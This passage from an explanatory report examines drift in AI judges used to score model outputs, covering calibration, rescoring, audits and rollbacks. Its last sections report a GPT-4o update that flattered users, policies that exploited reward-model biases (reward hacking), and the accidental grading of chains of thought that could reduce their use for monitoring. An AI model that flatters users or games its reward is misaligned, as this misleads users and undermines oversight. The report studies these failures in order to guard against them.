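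| 100,000 | 5,000 | $10,000 | ±0.04 | ±0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | $100,000 | ±0.01 | ±0.12 |

A 5 percent rule gives a rough answer for the small job and wastes money on the large one. Most of the extra precision for a million outputs would be illusory, because differences between reviewers would cause an error larger than 0.01.

The cost rises with the number of separate estimates a developer needs. In a training run with a million scored outputs, the developer might check ten checkpoints. At each one, people could review 400 random outputs, 100 flagged ones and 100 that experts have already scored. Those 6,000 reviews would take 300 hours and cost $12,000, compared with $200,000 for reviewing 10 percent of the outputs. But if the developer wants a separate estimate with the same precision for each of five topics, the random reviews alone rise from 4,000 to 20,000 and cost $40,000. Estimates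 of the change between checkpoints are also less precise than estimates for a single checkpoint. If two estimates each have a margin of error of 0.12, the difference between them has a margin of about 0.17.

Beck and colleagues hired cheaper reviewers, at £1.95 for ten items, or about 20 pence each. But those reviewers missed more than two-thirds of the errors that required understanding the rules, and a policy in training is likely to exploit errors of that kind. Long technical answers could cost far more than $2 each to check, because a specialist may need half an hour for each one. At $100 an hour, 400 such reviews would cost $20,000 per checkpoint, and the developer would probably have to accept fewer checkpoints or a wider margin.

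## What should be done once drift is found?

English exam boards can adjust the marks given by an examiner who is consistently too harsh or too generous. Sykes and colleagues call this "scaling" and note that it keeps the examiner's scripts in the same rank order.

Scaling can't correct unpredictable marking. Cassidy reports in *'Erratic' marking deterred students* that an experienced examiner for the exam board Edexcel marked religious studies papers with "no rhyme nor reason". The board re-marked the papers of every candidate from nine schools, and 340 students' results went up.

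A developer whose judge has changed faces a similar choice, with somewhat different options:

| Response in essay scoring | Closest option for an AI judge | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Give feedback or retrain the rater | Edit the judge's prompt | Other scores may change too |
| Remove the rater | Withhold the new judge or restore the old one | The old judge may no longer exist |
| Adjust the scores statistically | Recalibrate | Can't repair a changed order |
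| Rescore the responses | Have one judge score the stored outputs again | Doesn't change a model already trained on the scores |
| Drop a question from the trend | Stop comparing scores across the change | Breaks the trend |
| None | Return the trained model to an earlier checkpoint | Loses everything learned since |

Sometimes the right response to drift is to stop comparing scores from before and after it. Donoghue and Sgammato write that drift may force a testing program to treat a question used on two occasions as two different questions or, in extreme cases, to leave it out the second time. They note that replacing a scoring engine, even with an improved version, raises the same issues. The equivalent on a product dashboard would be to start a new trend line on the day the AI judge changed.

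ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* advises testing programs to set their rescoring policies before human scoring begins. The same advice suits developers, because someone who has already seen that a new judge makes the product look better has a reason not to rescore.

### Moved origin, changed order, lost resolution

Zhang and Yang match the repair to the kind of change. They describe a judge's score for an output $x$ as

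$$s(x) = g\big(w \cdot z(x) + b\big)$$

where $z(x)$ is the judge's assessment of the output on each criterion, $w$ is the weight of each criterion, and $b$ is a constant. The function $g$ turns the total into a score, and a higher total always gets a higher score. A change in $b$ moves the origin of the scale. A change in the relative weights can change the order of the outputs. A flatter $g$ loses resolution, because different totals get nearly the same score.

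In this invented example, the old judge gives soundness three-quarters of the weight and novelty one-quarter.

| Output | Soundness | Novelty | Old judge | Moved origin | Changed order | Lost resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| C | 9 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 |

If drift has only shifted every score by the same amount, a developer can estimate that amount by calibrating on an anchor set and then subtract it from every score.

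The "changed order" column shows the scores if the new judge swaps the two weights. The average is still 6, but B and C have changed places. To recover the old scores from the new ones, the developer would need a function $f$ with $f(8) = 6$ and $f(6) = 8$. No monotone rescaling can do this, because a monotone rescaling never reverses the order of two scores.

A lookup table that swaps 6 and 8 doesn't work either. Suppose a fourth output has a 6 for both soundness and novelty. Both judges give it a 6, so $f(6)$ would have to be 6 for that output and 8 for C. Because the developer can't recover the old score from the new one alone, they have to rescore the outputs so that all the scores come from the same judge, or keep using the old judge.

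When every output gets a 7, no calculation can tell them apart, and Zhang and Yang recommend withholding the new judge.

### How three judges changed

Zhang and Yang compared old and new versions of three open-weight models on 348 proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions with known reviewer scores. They used 48 as anchors, including 12 sound proposals and 12 with serious flaws. In the table, shifts are in standard deviations, and rank agreement is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two versions put the proposals in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

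| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Shift on other proposals | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Rank agreement between versions | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Pairs of proposals with tied scores | 18% | 26% | 86% |

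Gemma's shift on the other proposals could be due to chance. The other two models became more lenient, so a developer can't assume that a newer judge will be stricter.

Mistral lost resolution, giving 93 percent of proposals the same score. Its written explanations were still specific to each proposal, so a developer who read a few would probably not have noticed the problem. When asked only to list faults, Mistral found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones.

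Choosing proposals at random would change 70 percent of the selection on average, so Mistral's 59 percent is close to chance. Mistral's exact figure is doubtful, because with so many ties the selection depends on how a program breaks them. In a later comparison in the same paper, between 34 and 52 percent of the selection changed for all three models.

Some turnover also occurs without a new version. When the same version of Qwen scored the proposals twice, 24 to 29 percent of the proposals in its top 30 percent changed. After subtracting this kind of noise, the version change added about 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 14 for Mistral and 35 for Gemma. Zhang and Yang therefore class Qwen's drift as mainly a moved origin and Gemma's as a changed order.

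They also point out that the new Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the proposals human reviewers rated lowest, but 0.43 more lenient on those rated highest. This is weaker evidence of a change in ranking than they suggest, because a judge that only spread its scores further apart would produce the same pattern. A simple rescaling could correct that. The extra turnover in Gemma's ranking is better evidence.

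Zhang and Yang tested how much rescaling could correct by fitting a linear map, which multiplies every old score by one number and adds another. Even when fitted on the full pool, the map reduced the standard deviation of the differences between versions by less than 8 percent, from 1.14 to 1.06 for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma.

For Qwen, much of the remaining difference between versions was noise. When both versions scored the proposals again, the new differences correlated at only 0.25 with the first set, compared with 0.81 for Gemma. Gemma's two versions consistently disagreed about particular proposals, and no single formula could remove those disagreements.

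### Calibration can make scores worse

Before collecting the data, Zhang and Yang decided that a linear correction fitted on 24 anchors would pass only if it removed at least two-thirds of the average gap on other proposals. The correction failed for both models. It changed Qwen's gap from 0.18 standard deviations to 0.20 in the opposite direction, and increased Gemma's from less than 0.06 to 0.74.

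This was partly because the old Gemma's scores for the anchors ranged only from 6 to 8, which was too narrow to show how much to stretch the scale. Fitting the correction on 80 randomly chosen proposals instead of the anchors removed a median of 81 percent of Qwen's average gap, but only 25 percent of Gemma's. A developer should therefore calibrate on outputs that resemble the live ones and cover the score range. Sunkavalli, whose calibration also worked better for averages than for individual essays, recommends using 30 to 100 human-scored essays and recalibrating before mixing scores from different versions.

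### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls on anchors before a new judge scores anything that matters. The developer asks three questions in order:

1. Can the new judge still tell outputs apart? If more than half of its scores are the same, or if sound and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart, withhold it.
2. Has the order changed by more than noise? If the two versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself on a second run, rescore the outputs or keep the old judge.
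3. Has only the level moved? If more than 10 percent of pass-or-fail decisions differ, calibrate on the anchors.

Zhang and Yang later tried this on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. On the 48 anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 but still clearly separated sound proposals from flawed ones. The two versions disagreed on 12.5 percent of pass-or-fail decisions, which suggested calibration as the remedy. On 220 other proposals, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations, and the versions disagreed on 33 percent of decisions. Using the anchors to adjust the old scores to the new scale cut the disagreement to 19 percent, although they added that calculation after their planned analysis. The audit also suggested calibration for a switch from DeepSeek's flash model to its pro model, but they didn't test whether calibrating helped.

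Zhang and Yang caution that they formalized the thresholds after seeing data from the first three models. They fixed the thresholds before testing GPT and DeepSeek, so those tests are fairer. But those tests applied only the thresholds for lost resolution and pass-or-fail decisions, not the one for changed order.

That omission matters because Qwen, Gemma and Mistral all met the condition for a changed order. GPT also met it on the anchors, where rank agreement was 0.85 between versions and 0.89 and 0.92 within them. A developer who followed the steps literally would have rescored Qwen's and GPT's outputs instead of calibrating. The results support calibration for comparing averages, but rescoring is safer when rankings or individual decisions matter.

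The audit also has to use outputs from the task in question. On 48 pieces of code, the new Mistral matched its predecessor's score no more than 31 percent of the time, but it distinguished correct code from faulty code about as well.

### Rescoring, restoring the old judge, or editing the prompt

Rescoring is much cheaper with an AI judge than with people. At the average price per call in Sunkavalli's study, rescoring 100,000 outputs would cost about $420. A developer can also rescore only some of the outputs. In a simulation with Qwen, Zhang and Yang tried to predict which proposals the new version would put in its top 30 percent. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the new judge, rather than with people, the old scores reached 0.78 and calibration raised this to 0.83. With 80 to 150 calls to the new judge and a more elaborate statistical model, the predictions reached 0.90 to 0.94.

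Palermo recommends a similar economy for human scoring, in which a program systematically rescores the responses most likely to have wrong scores.

If the provider still offers the old judge, restoring it makes new scores comparable with old ones. But the old judge may be worse. Of the six open-weight judges in Zhang and Yang's study, the new Gemma agreed best with human reviewers about soundness, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five. Going back to the old Gemma would make new scores comparable with old ones but less accurate. Rescoring the stored outputs with the new Gemma would make the scores comparable without losing accuracy.

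Editing the prompt is the closest equivalent to giving a rater feedback, and it helped somewhat with Mistral. When Zhang and Yang reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the share of anchors that received the most common score fell from 90 to 65 percent, but the scores were still much less spread out than the old version's. Changing the temperature made little difference.

Adding information to the prompt was less useful. Giving both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal hardly narrowed the gap between them, and irrelevant facts in the same format narrowed it more. After any edit, the developer has to audit the judge again.

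### When the scores have already trained a model

When PARCC deleted a failed rater's scores, other raters could rescore the essays. Deleting an AI judge's scores from the log would not change a model already trained on them, because the model's weights contain no separate record of each score and each update builds on the ones before it.

The closest equivalent is to restore a checkpoint, a copy of the model being trained that was saved before the judge changed. Suppose the judge changed at step 230, the developer noticed at step 300, and the training program saves a checkpoint every 50 steps. The developer would go back to step 200 and lose 100 steps of learning, including whatever the model learned from correct scores. Not every drift justifies restoring a checkpoint, because a uniform change in severity often cancels out in training.

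Returning to earlier checkpoints can add many training steps. *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares two systems in which AI agents supervised a training run and could change its settings. One agent returned to earlier checkpoints four times and spent 122 of its 273 steps repeating earlier step numbers. The other system, AutoRL, withdrew four of its 20 changes without going back. This saved time, but the withdrawn changes still affected the model's weights.

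*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. The problem was therefore a changed mix of rewards, not a drifting judge. OpenAI edited the system prompt on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Rolling back the update was certain to remove what the model had learned from it, but also removed any improvements it had made.

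A rollback also can't undo a model's effects on other models trained on its outputs. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76 percent of the datasets OpenAI examined, that reward favoured answers containing these words. The habit spread to answers given without the personality, and many examples of it entered the training data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so it had to add an instruction against the habit to its coding product. A developer who restores a checkpoint should also check any data that the affected model helped to produce.

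The alternative to a rollback is to keep training with a corrected reward. *IR$^3$* (2026) proposes several ways to do this, including penalizing the features that a model has learned to exploit and fine-tuning it on its own cleaner answers. The closest experimental evidence comes from another run by Tang and colleagues, in which an automatic grader misread some mathematical answers. AutoRL repaired the grader at steps 3, 6, 10 and 38 without returning to an earlier checkpoint. Accuracy rose from 65.5 to 73.2 percent by step 64, but fell to 56.1 percent in a run with the original settings.

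This shows that a reward can be repaired during training, but it is weak evidence that further training can undo damage. Three of the four repairs came in the first ten steps, when the two runs were still performing about equally. AutoRL also added a penalty that limited how much the model could change, which may explain part of the difference.

A corrected reward can also fail again. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers added about 15,000 answer pairs to a reward model's training data to remove biases that a policy had exploited. The retrained model was about as accurate as before and still vulnerable to exploitation. The researchers favour adding penalties during training as new exploits appear, which avoids retraining the reward model or restarting the policy.

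*BiasReducer* (2026) reports better results from editing a reward model. Policies trained with the edited version were less wordy and less sycophantic, and the quality of their answers did not decline. But these policies were trained with the edited model from the start, so the result doesn't show whether it can correct a policy that has already learned these habits.

The length of training after a repair also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested repaired rewards by training policies from scratch. Longer training improved the policy in a pandemic simulation, but in a glucose monitoring simulation the policy got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. The researchers suggest training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair.

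A developer may also investigate whether a mistaken reward did harm before deciding whether to undo it. OpenAI did this after accidentally grading some models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, and concluded that the training was unlikely to have made that reasoning much less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* largely agrees, but its author writes that the evidence removed only about 80 percent of the extra concern about deploying those models.
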